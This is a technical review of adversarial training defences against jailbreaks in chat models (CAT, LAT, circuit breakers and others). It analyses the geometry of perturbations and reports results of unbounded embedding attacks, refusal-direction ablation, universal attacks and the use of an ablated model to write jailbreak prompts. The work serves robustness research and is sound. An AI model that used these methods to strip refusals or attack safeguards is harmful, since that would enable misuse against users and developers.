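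The two are the same except that the refusal y and the harmful answer ŷ are swapped. The second term of the defence is an away loss with a floor, so once P(ŷ) is close to zero, lowering it further gains nothing. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried this version in CAT and got a considerably worse balance between robustness and usefulness, so whether it helps seems to depend on the rest of the method.

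The attack changes activations at four layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30 in the jailbreak experiments), with a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer. It changes them only at the token positions of the request. To preserve ordinary behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues either mixed normal conversations into the training data or, for Llama-3-8B, penalised the model for departing from its original predictions on such conversations.

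| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| Training compute | none | 1× | 9× |

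The first six rows are attack success rates, averaged over three training runs for the trained models. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. AutoPrompt is an older attack that searches over tokens. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

The LAT version does better than refusal training on every attack except direct requests, where both score zero, but it scores 2.6 points lower on MMLU. Ordinary refusal training made this model more vulnerable to PAIR, raising its score from 0.089 to 0.143, so the LAT version's 0.033 is a smaller improvement over the original model than over the refusal-trained one. In the last column, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with training against embedding attacks like those in CAT, so the table does not separate the effects of the two defences.

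All the success rates may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues read samples and estimated that, for some attacks, most of the answers their StrongREJECT grader marked as successful were false positives. They could also still jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand with ordinary prompts.

On Llama-2-7B, R2D2 needed 6,558 times the computation of plain refusal training, while the LAT version needed 9 times and matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. The difference in GPU hours was smaller, a factor of about 36. Sheshadri and colleagues left a comparison with circuit breakers, another defence that works on activations, to later research.

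### How the researchers chose ε

None of these papers derives ε from what an attacker could do. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by hyperparameter sweep in every experiment, keeping the values that worked best. Casper and colleagues trained with a range of limits and compared the resulting combinations of accuracy and robustness. They add that the size of a perturbation in a hidden layer is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way, because one neuron may vary far more than its neighbour, whereas pixels all have comparable ranges. Using a distance that corrects for this made no clear difference to their results.

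In their main text, Xhonneux and colleagues report caps of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, with an ε of 0.075 for Zephyr and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3. Their appendix lists different values for some runs, with 0.3 for the CAT versions of Gemma and Phi-3 and 0.05 for the CAPO version of Phi-3. If the appendix is right, the cap for Phi-3 differed by a factor of six between the two training methods. The developer's choice of loss function doesn't change what an attacker can do to Phi-3, so at least one of those caps cannot reflect an attacker's actual limits.

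To look for a good compromise between robustness and usefulness, they also trained seven versions of Gemma with values of ε between 0.00125 and 0.3 and different values of β, then compared each version's resistance to GCG with its MMLU score. According to the main text, a larger ε made the model more robust and less useful, but the appendix describes the opposite trend.

For a defence against text attacks, it is sensible to choose the ε that gives the best results against real prompts. The 5% in the developer's test is a value that happened to work for Mistral and Llama-2.

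Casper and colleagues suggested a more demanding goal for later work, which is to train a model never to produce a given set of harmful strings, even under weakly restricted attacks on its activations.

### A theory of why embedding attacks help against text

CAT trains on vectors that match no token, yet it improves resistance to prompts made entirely of tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* gives the first mathematical account of this, for a model much simpler than a chatbot. The model is a linear transformer, which has no MLP and no softmax in its attention. Its prompt contains N input-output pairs from a linear function, followed by a new input whose output it has to predict.

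During training, an attacker may move the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time a different attacker changes the raw inputs of the last M examples, each by up to ρ, before the model embeds them. The test attacker corresponds to someone who adds a string of text to the end of a prompt. If W is the trained embedding matrix and σ₁ to σ_d are its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions, then the expected error R under the test attack satisfies

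$$R\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The radius ε appears only in the denominator, so for a given embedding matrix, training against larger embedding changes lowers the bound on the damage that input changes can do. Because ε is raised to the fourth power, it has little effect until it is about as large as the smallest singular value.

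The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so the true error may not fall as ε rises. The proof also replaces the training problem with an easier one that has a larger loss. The error is in predicting a number, so the link to refusals is an analogy, which the paper defends by comparing the structure of the two problems.

The theorem also assumes a limit, ρ, on the test attacker. The bound's numerator contains ρ², so the bound grows indefinitely as ρ increases, and the theorem gives no guarantee against an unlimited attacker. This fits a result by Anwar and colleagues (2025), cited in the paper, that someone who can change a single example by any amount can make such a model predict any value.

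The theorem suggests that very large and very small singular values are both harmful. The paper's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty to CAT that pulls the singular values of a language model's embedding matrix closer together. The tests covered six models, six text-based attacks and 100 harmful requests, with five tries per request. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded in 41.0% of tries against the original model, 23.6% after CAT and 15.6% after ER-CAT. On Vicuna-7B, ER-CAT was slightly less robust than CAT but kept much more of the model's usefulness. All these experiments kept the radius ε at 0.05, so they test the penalty but not the predicted effect of the radius.

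These experiments also suggest that CAT can reduce a model's usefulness more than the original CAT experiments indicated. A judge model compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. It preferred the original Mistral-7B's answers in 91.0% of comparisons, the CAT version's in 15.8% and the ER-CAT version's in 29.1%. The losses for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 were much smaller. The training settings differed from those in the original experiments, where Mistral lost fewer than four points on MMLU, but a multiple-choice test like MMLU can easily miss a decline in the quality of longer answers.

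### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed a different part of CAT. The usual loss is an average over the training examples, so a few requests on which the attack still works barely affect it. Their method, WARDEN, trains on the worst reweighting of the examples that stays within a fixed distance of equal weights. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For losses L₁ to Lₙ, the model minimises

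$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big\}$$

where r is the permitted distance, κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable and λ adjusts itself during training. In effect, each example receives a weight proportional to e^{L_i/(λ+κ)}. With losses of 1 and 3 and λ + κ = 1, the harder example gets 88% of the weight. With λ + κ = 10 it gets 55%, which is close to a plain average.

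The paper also writes ε for r. This ε limits how far the training data may shift, not the size of a change to the embeddings. WARDEN uses the same embedding attack and budget as the method it builds on.

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on 40 HarmBench requests, using the plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, and adding it to CAT cut the rate from 10.0% to about 5.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN cut the rate to zero, but that model complied with only 65% of harmless requests. WARDEN appears to make better use of a given set of embedding attacks, but all four tests used text, so they provide no evidence about larger embedding attacks.

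### Training on activation shifts of a fixed length

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, tested the activations directly. Their activation steering attack adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model generates each token. The attack starts from some vector v and first gives it the mean μ and standard deviation s of the activation h that it will alter:

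$$\delta=\mu(h)+\frac{v-\mu(v)}{s(v)}\,s(h)$$

This step is meant to keep the shift similar to normal activations, because shifts without it can make the output degenerate. The formula also makes the shift as long as the activation. The squared norm of a vector with d entries is d(μ² + s²), and δ and h have the same μ and s, so ‖δ‖ = ‖h‖. Gu and colleagues call these shifts small, but their size relative to the activation is 100%.

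Even random vectors of this length often broke the refusals. Gu and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests, adding a random vector at one layer at a time, with one attempt per layer (28 attempts per request on Qwen). The attack worked at one or more layers for 89% of requests on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the single most vulnerable layer, random vectors worked for 45% of requests on Qwen and 41% on Llama, while vectors computed from the gradient worked for 74% and 82%.

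Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 successful attacks on eight models into a benchmark, ASABench, which records the layer at which each attack worked. Layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT) fine-tunes a model on one part of the benchmark while perturbing the layers that proved most fragile. They report that the trained models resist the held-out attacks better and keep their general abilities.

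Unlike the main tests of the other methods, this test attacks the activations, so it provides some evidence about an attacker who can reach them. But the held-out attacks are of the same kind as those used in training, and the formula scales every shift to the length of the activation. A good score on ASABench is therefore evidence of robustness to shifts of that type and length. An attacker with the weights could use a longer shift, change several layers together, or search for a direction that works better against the newly trained model.

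### What happened outside the training limit

A defence can look robust because its gradients have become useless for finding attacks, even though the weaknesses remain. To rule this out, Xhonneux and colleagues ran an embedding attack on all their models with no limit on the size of the changes. The loss on the harmful target fell to zero for every model, past the point at which a model starts to comply with all the requests. They write that the unconstrained attack "breaks all our models". Within the limit used in training, the trained models held out better than the originals.

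The experiment measured how probable the start of a compliant answer became, but no grader checked whether a useful answer followed. It still shows that an unbounded attack overcomes these models' refusals. This does not contradict the paper's main claim, which is about text.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested an attack that changes the model's weights rather than its activations. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, then fine-tuned it on two examples from the forgotten material, up to 20 times over. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

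Sorted by attacker, the evidence from these papers is very uneven:

| Attacker | Tests that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| API customer | Text attacks on models trained with CAT, CAPO, LAT, ER-CAT and WARDEN | Success rates usually fall a lot, with exceptions for PAIR |
| Customer of a host that enforces the cap | Embedding attacks within the training limit, by Xhonneux and colleagues | Trained models resist better than the originals |
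| Holder of the weights | Uncapped embedding attack by Xhonneux and colleagues; fine-tuning on two examples by Sheshadri and colleagues | Refusals fail in every model; most of the forgotten knowledge returns |

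## What the norm of a change measures inside a transformer

A norm cap limits the length of δ, but much of what a transformer computes depends on direction, because each block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. The developer's 5% cap is therefore easier to interpret as an angle. A δ 5% as long as the original vector can turn that vector by at most 2.9°. This figure follows from elementary geometry, as do the other angles and thresholds below, except where they come from a named paper.

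### Relative size and angle

The relative size of a change is its norm divided by the norm of the vector it alters:

$$\rho=\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|h\|}$$

An attacker with a budget of ρ can move the tip of h anywhere inside a ball of radius ρ‖h‖. If ρ is below 1, the origin lies outside this ball. The reachable vector that leans farthest from h then just touches the ball's surface, where it meets the radius at a right angle. In the resulting triangle, h is the hypotenuse and the radius is the side opposite the angle, so

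$$\theta_{\max}=\arcsin\rho$$

The largest angle by which the attacker can turn h is 5.7° at ρ = 0.1, 17.5° at 0.3 and 30° at 0.5. Once ρ exceeds 1, the origin is inside the ball and the attacker can reach any direction, including the opposite of h.

Most changes turn the vector by less than the maximum. If δ = −h/2, then ρ is 0.5 but the direction stays the same, so the next block receives the same normalised input, although later layers' additions have more weight because the vector is shorter. A random δ in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to h, so it turns h by about arctan ρ, which is 26.6° at ρ = 0.5 and 45° at ρ = 1. Gu and colleagues tested random shifts as long as the activation, which would turn it by about 45° if they were close to perpendicular to it.

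The length of a change means little unless it is compared with the length of the original vector. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that the average token embedding has a length of 457 in t5-large and 4.3 in roberta-large. A change of length 0.5 is about 0.1% of that length in t5-large and 12% in roberta-large.

Activations also vary in length from layer to layer. For this reason, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, set the strength of a steering vector relative to the activation that receives it:

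$$h'=h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat v$$

Here v̂ has length 1, so α is the relative size ρ, which they vary between 0 and 1. They point out that one fixed length would be negligible at some layers and overwhelming at others, and would not carry over between the three models they tested.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) mostly multiplies a steering vector by a raw coefficient, as high as 200 in some tests. The same coefficient can produce a change of a different relative size in each model, so the paper's strengths are not comparable with those of Xenos and colleagues.

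Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average embedding length, so their 5% is slightly more than 5% of a short embedding's length and slightly less than 5% of a long one's. The difference is probably small, since the standard deviation of embedding length is 12% to 14% of the average in roberta-large and t5-large.

### How far one token is from another

Suppose an attacker wants to replace one token's embedding with another of the same length, at an angle θ to the first. The required relative size is

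$$\rho=2\sin\frac{\theta}{2}=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

The distance between two embeddings of equal length, divided by that length, is √2 (about 1.41) if they are orthogonal and at most 2, when they point in opposite directions. If all embeddings were orthogonal, replacing one word with another would take a change about 14 times a budget of 0.1, or about 28 times the developer's 5%.

Most pairs of real token embeddings are nearly orthogonal. In *LLaCO*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined eight pretrained language models and found that over 94% of token pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, where 0 means orthogonal. Each model's average cosine was between 0.016 and 0.030. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also finds that embeddings are nearly orthogonal in various models, with a tail of more similar pairs that are related in form or meaning.

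Token embeddings are further from orthogonal in the older models in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, with an average cosine of 0.12 in t5-large and 0.32 in roberta-large. Most cosines are positive in almost all the models surveyed, and values near −1 seem not to occur, so the theoretical maximum of ρ = 2 is irrelevant to token swaps.

An attacker could also choose a similar token rather than an average one. Across the eight models of Jia and colleagues, the average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour ranged from 0.23 to 0.49. The table converts all these cosines into relative sizes, assuming embeddings of equal length. The last column gives the size at which the altered vector is equally close to both tokens, half the size of a full replacement.

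| Pair of tokens | Cosine | Angle | ρ for full replacement | ρ for halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly orthogonal | 0 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Average pair, upper end of eight models | 0.03 | 88° | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Average pair, t5-large | 0.12 | 83° | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| Average pair, roberta-large | 0.32 | 71° | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| Nearest token, model with the lowest average | 0.23 | 77° | 1.24 | 0.62 |
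| Nearest token, model with the highest average | 0.49 | 61° | 1.01 | 0.50 |

So the factor of 14 holds for an average pair in the eight models, while replacing a token with its nearest neighbour typically takes 10 to 12 times a budget of 0.1. That budget is enough only if the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.995, which makes them near-duplicates.

In continuous adversarial training, the ball around each token contains essentially no other tokens, not even close synonyms. The largest cap that Xhonneux and colleagues list, 0.3, is less than half the distance to a typical nearest neighbour. Their models' resistance to text attacks must therefore come from generalisation rather than from training on the same points that those attacks use.

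These distances relate to which token a vector most resembles. The model's behaviour can change at much smaller distances, and Xhonneux and colleagues found it worthwhile to train against changes of a few degrees.

A cap on δ doesn't apply to vectors that an attacker appends to the prompt, as Schwinn and colleagues do, because an appended vector has no original to be close to. A defender could instead require the vector to lie near some real token's embedding, but a limit of 0.1 lengths would exclude most of the space that embedding attacks can reach and text can't. For example, the midpoint between two orthogonal embeddings of equal length is 0.71 lengths from both. A limit on the vector's own length wouldn't help much either, because the attacker could still choose any direction, and the normalisation before the first block would rescale even a very short vector.

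### What normalisation does to a very large change

Suppose the attacker keeps the direction of δ fixed and multiplies it by a growing number c. The sum h + cδ then points more and more in the direction of δ:

$$\text{Norm}(h+c\,\delta)\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Norm}(\delta)\quad\text{as } c\to\infty$$

If cδ is ρ times as long as h, then adding h to cδ is a change of relative size 1/ρ. By the earlier formula, h + cδ therefore lies within arcsin(1/ρ) of the attacker's direction, which is 30° at ρ = 2, 5.7° at ρ = 10 and 0.6° at ρ = 100.

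Raising the budget from 0 to 1 widens the range of directions the attacker can give the vector. Above 1, the attacker can already send the next block a vector in any direction. Extra length still matters in later layers, because each layer adds its updates to the stream, and these change the direction of a longer vector less.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens in the limit. Each later block takes a normalised input, so its output stays bounded however large c becomes. If R is the sum of all the later updates, the scores for the next token are

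$$W_U\,\text{Norm}(h+c\,\delta+R)\;\longrightarrow\;W_U\,\text{Norm}(\delta)$$

The right-hand side contains neither h nor R, so the prompt no longer influences the next token. The attacker has effectively replaced the activation with their own vector, and making that vector longer has no further effect.

The proof assumes that the attacker adds a non-zero vector at every position. If the attacker changes only some positions, the others keep their own vectors and receive a bounded contribution from the changed ones through attention. An attacker who puts enormous vectors at ten positions of a prompt in effect chooses ten directions for the rest of the model to process.

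Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the activations of eleven language models towards concepts such as joy or medicine, and measured each model's error in predicting a million tokens of ordinary web text. The error rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths, as the theorem predicts. At a coefficient of 200, the most probable next tokens included "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for the medical vector, and "happiness" and "laughter" for the joy vector.

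Even along one direction, a larger change doesn't always have more of the intended effect. For a simplified model without attention or normalisation, the same paper proves that the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as steering strength increases, while only a few tokens keep gaining probability. Its experiments on real models show the same pattern. An attacker with no limit on the norm therefore has good reason to look for a strength that works instead of using the largest possible one, especially since very strong steering also makes the output incoherent.

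In an unbounded attack, the attacker may make a change of any size, but the change they use could still be small. To compare such an attack with a bounded defence, a reader needs to know the relative size of the changes that succeeded.

### Why changes of the same size differ in effect

Jia and colleagues calculated how much random noise it takes before another token matches the noisy embedding's direction better than the original does. Let a be the cosine between two tokens' embeddings, d the number of dimensions, and κ the typical length of the noise relative to the embedding. The probability that one particular rival overtakes the original is

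$$p(\kappa)=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d\,(1-a)}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ̄(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With d = 4,096, a = 0.49 and noise as long as the embedding itself, x is about 32. An event 32 standard deviations from the mean will never happen in practice. Even with some 130,000 rivals, the noise had to be 14.2 times as long as the embedding before one of them overtook the original half the time.

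A deliberately chosen change reaches the halfway point to a typical nearest neighbour at a ρ of 0.5 to 0.62. Random noise has to be more than 20 times as long to affect the token's identity as much, because its length is spread thinly over thousands of dimensions.

Steering experiments also show how much direction matters. Xenos and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the direction, using the best strength for each from the same range of relative sizes. The standard method takes the difference between the average activations on two sets of text. Their method also removes variation that the target concept shares with other concepts. On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.48 with the standard method and 0.84 with theirs.

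#### Directional ablation

Directional ablation is an attack whose size the attacker doesn't choose at all. It removes the component of an activation along a direction r̂ of length 1:

$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r,\qquad \rho=\frac{|\hat r\cdot h|}{\|h\|}=|\cos\varphi|$$

Here φ is the angle between h and r̂. The change is small when h is nearly perpendicular to r̂ and large when they are nearly parallel. Since the result is perpendicular to the removed component, ablation turns h by arcsin ρ, the largest angle a change of that size can produce.

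Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a refusal direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then ablated this direction at every layer and position and tested the models on 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these requests, while the ablated models refused fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga.

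The same ablation can be built permanently into the weights. Arditi and colleagues tested that version on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt:

| Model | Attack success rate with system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
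| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for someone who holds the weights, since they can omit the system prompt. The edit did little harm to general ability. For the largest model in each family, MMLU scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

The geometry may explain this selectivity. On Qwen-1.8B, Arditi and colleagues plotted the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt, which is the ρ of an ablation at that point. The cosine was very high for harmful requests and much lower for harmless ones. Ablation therefore makes its largest changes where the model is about to refuse. Adding a fixed vector shifts activations by the same distance for every request, and their measurements suggest that this disturbs ordinary text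 more than ablation does.

The developer's 5% test covers ablation on a harmful request only if this cosine is at most 0.05. Above that, the ablation lies outside the tested ball, and a model could pass the test and still lose its refusals. Testing random changes of the same length as the ablation would be a poor substitute, because in 4,096 dimensions such a change typically shifts the refusal component along r̂ by only about 1/64, or 1.6%, of what ablation removes.

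Despite that calculation, random shifts as long as the activation often broke refusals in tests by Gu and colleagues. At the most vulnerable layer, vectors computed from the gradient succeeded at most about twice as often, a far smaller gap than a factor of 64. A random change that large disturbs many other parts of the computation, and refusal may not depend only on the component along r̂.

Later research supports the second explanation. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed by type, and some components of refusal remained after ablation. Yet steering along any of the directions produced a similar trade-off,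 in which reducing refusals of harmless requests also reduced refusals of harmful ones. The paper attributes this to a core that all the types share, plus features that shape the style of each refusal.

Removing several directions needn't require a very large change. For k mutually perpendicular directions, the relative size is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\cos^2\varphi_1+\dots+\cos^2\varphi_k}$$

Five directions that each have a cosine of 0.2 with the activation give ρ = 0.45, while one gives 0.2. The value of ρ can never exceed 1, because an attacker can't remove more than the whole activation.

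### How limits on single vectors add up

A per-token cap of ε allows a change with a combined norm of up to √n · ε over n tokens. The norm of the prompt's embeddings taken together also grows with √n, so the cap doesn't allow a proportionally larger change to a longer prompt. For example, changing every token's embedding by 5% of its norm changes the prompt as a whole by 5%.

A single cap on the whole prompt is looser, since an attacker can spend all of it on one token. If the embeddings have equal lengths and the cap is 5% of their combined norm, the attacker can change one token by

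$$\rho=0.05\sqrt n$$

Suppose each token's embedding has norm 1 and the attacker can change the whole prompt by up to 5% of its norm. In a 400-token prompt, the attacker can apply a change of norm 1 to a single token, enough to turn its embedding by almost 90°. With more than 400 tokens, the attacker can turn it in any direction. With 800 tokens, the change can reach √2, enough to replace the token with one orthogonal to it. A 5% limit on the whole prompt is therefore a very different test from a 5% limit on each token.

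Limits on separate layers add up faster because every change stays in the residual stream. If K layers each permit a change of length ε at the same position, the changes can add up to √K · ε if they are perpendicular to one another and K · ε if they all point the same way. Angles accumulate too. Ignoring the updates that the model itself makes in between, 5% at each of 32 layers allows a total turn of

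$$32\times 2.87^\circ\approx 92^\circ$$

An attacker who stays within 5% at every layer could therefore turn an activation until it is perpendicular to its original direction. The model's own updates may counteract or amplify these changes, so finding the actual effect requires an experiment.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of four layers its own limit when they trained models with LAT. If each limit were 5%, the attack could turn an activation by about 11.5° in total, compared with 2.9° at a single layer. Checking each layer against a 5% cap would therefore not keep the activation within 5% of its original value, so a host that lets customers edit every layer would have to track the accumulated change at each position.

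## What happened when the limit was lifted

Researchers who test image classifiers expect an attack with no limit on δ to succeed every time, because the attacker can choose a picture x′ that the classifier labels "dog" and set δ = x′ − x, which turns any picture x into x′. If an unbounded attack works on only 90% of pictures, the search for δ was too weak on the rest. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, describe the 100% success rate as a finding from other fields. They cite Athalye and Carlini (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) for practices that help researchers notice implausibly high claims of robustness.

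### Whether the 100% rule applies to language models

Schwinn and Geisler warn that the rule may not simply transfer to attacks on a chat model's refusals. One difficulty is that the argument for images assumes that a suitable x′ exists, but no input can draw out facts that a chat model never learned.

Embedding attacks usually optimize for a short compliant opening, but the grader scores the text that follows. As a result, the loss can reach zero on a request where the attack fails. Schwinn and Geisler saw some models produce the compliant opening and then repeat meaningless filler from the attack's starting point.

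A result below 100% can thus have causes other than a weak search, so for language models the rule is better treated as a warning sign. One can check by running the same attack on the original, undefended model. If the attack often fails there too, its low score on the defended model is little evidence that the defence works.

### Unbounded embedding attacks on ordinary chat models

*Soft Prompt Threats* appears to be the first systematic study of unbounded embedding attacks on chat models. Schwinn and colleagues appended vectors to each harmful request and left the request's own embeddings unchanged because, according to the preprint, changing them risked overfitting the attack and degrading the text. They set no norm limit because they wanted to know the model's worst-case behaviour.

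Schwinn and colleagues optimised a separate attack for each HarmBench request and succeeded on 100% of requests for every model. The undefended models included Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and the attack also reached 100% in a further test on Llama-3-70B. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which produce text, reached at most 34.5% on Llama-2. An "adaptive" text attack reached 100% on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama-2, but it needs a template engineered by hand for each model.

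The success rate reached 100% partly because the researchers graded 20 outputs per request, spaced over the course of the search, and counted a success if any of them was harmful. In the preprint, which used other requests and a cruder grader, the success rate on a single harmful request rose from 68.5% to 100% when the researchers queried the model repeatedly during the search instead of stopping at the first compliant opening. The higher rate is the relevant one for an attacker who has the weights, but it isn't comparable to the rates for text attacks that get one graded answer per request.

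The embedding attacks were also fast, taking 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, while the text attacks took between about 210 and 2,200 seconds. These times probably stop at the first success, since the averages were hardly longer for the two defended models, even though the search on them could run for ten times as many steps as on the others.

#### One attack for many requests

Schwinn and colleagues compared universal attacks on Llama-2 with fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. The two versions of their paper give slightly different results:

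| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests used to build the attack | 25% | 50% |
| Embedding attack, success on unseen requests | 93.6% | 91.6% |
| Fine-tuning, success on unseen requests | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Steps the embedding attack needed to match fine-tuning | 30 | 9 |

The fine-tuning result is identical in both versions, although the researchers changed the requests and how they split them, so they may have reused the older number. A lead of three to five points over one short fine-tuning run is also too small to show that embedding attacks are more effective than fine-tuning in general. But the comparison shows that an attacker can get a similar success rate without changing any weights. The embedding attack needed less memory and no examples of harmful answers.

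In the preprint, universal attacks from the last optimisation step did worse than those from earlier steps. The vectors seem to overfit the requests used to build them, which may also explain why attacks with more vectors worked less well on Vicuna than attacks with fewer.

#### From embeddings back to text

Schwinn and colleagues also tested whether the method could help an attacker who can only enter text. They replaced each optimised vector with the nearest token's embedding, but the resulting text was not an effective attack, which is unsurprising given the large distances between token embeddings.

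An indirect route worked better. The researchers applied a universal embedding attack to Llama-2 and then asked the model to write jailbreak prompts in ordinary language. With 200 such prompts for each unseen request, the success rate was 43.6%. Without the embedding attack, Llama-2 generally declined to write the prompts, and the rate was zero. An attacker with one model's weights can therefore use that model to write prompts that other people could try through an API, although this experiment doesn't establish how well the prompts work on commercial models.

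In the preprint, the researchers say they did not explore whether a model's robustness is related to the size of the change needed to break it. Their results show that unbounded attacks succeed, but not whether those attacks used changes larger than a typical training cap.

### How circuit breakers work

CAT and LAT train a model against changes up to a fixed size, so it is unsurprising that they fail against larger ones. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried a defence with no such limit. They reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever the attack. If training disrupts those states, the defender doesn't have to anticipate the attack.

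Their main method, representation rerouting, compares the activations of the model in training, h_cb, with those of a frozen copy of the original, h_orig. It uses one set of harmful texts x_s and another set x_r of ordinary conversations, plus refusals for Llama-3. The loss is

$$L=c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),h_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|h_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-h_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

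The first term penalizes the model when its activations on harmful text point in a similar direction to the original activations, and falls to zero once the two are at least 90° apart. The second term penalizes changes to activations on ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, the altered activations should make it produce a refusal or incoherent text.

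By the geometry in the previous section, an attacker who edits a rerouted activation directly needs a change longer than the activation itself (a relative size above 1) to turn it back through 90°. But an attacker who changes the input embeddings can also search for ones that lead to the harmful answer without the activations ever taking the rerouted direction.

Zou and colleagues tested two models with attacks that the training had not used. The table gives success rates in per cent, before and after circuit-breaker training:

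| Attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4 → 6.8 | 8.3 → 0.0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |
| Activation attack on refusal | 73.7 → 6.2 | 91.2 → 8.7 |

The defence did little harm to scores on standard benchmarks. On a set of real user conversations, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

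The embedding row is suspicious under the 100% rule, even for the undefended models. The attack had no size limit, yet it failed on almost 20% of requests to the original Llama-3 and 8% of requests to the original Mistral. Some of its failures on the defended models could therefore be due to the attack itself.

### The re-test of circuit breakers

Schwinn and Geisler reran the embedding attack on the two circuit-breaker models with the original code and used the HarmBench classifier to grade the outputs. They improved how the search updates the vectors and started the search from a more sensible point. In a further test, they graded several outputs for each request.

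| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test by Zou and colleagues | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Better search and 20 graded outputs per request | 100% | 100% |

The better search added about 42 percentage points on both models without extra computation. The additional outputs then added 43 points on Mistral and 48 on Llama-3.

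That split depends on the order in which the researchers made the changes, because they did not report the old search with 20 graded outputs. Suppose the old attack had a 9.6% chance of success on every request to Llama-3, and the 20 outputs were independent. It would then succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.096)^{20}\approx 87\%$$

For Mistral, the same calculation gives 97%. The true values would be lower, since some requests are harder than others and the outputs come from successive stages of one search. Still, extra tries alone might have broken much of the defence. The middle row is the better evidence that the original search was weak, because it doesn't rely on extra tries.

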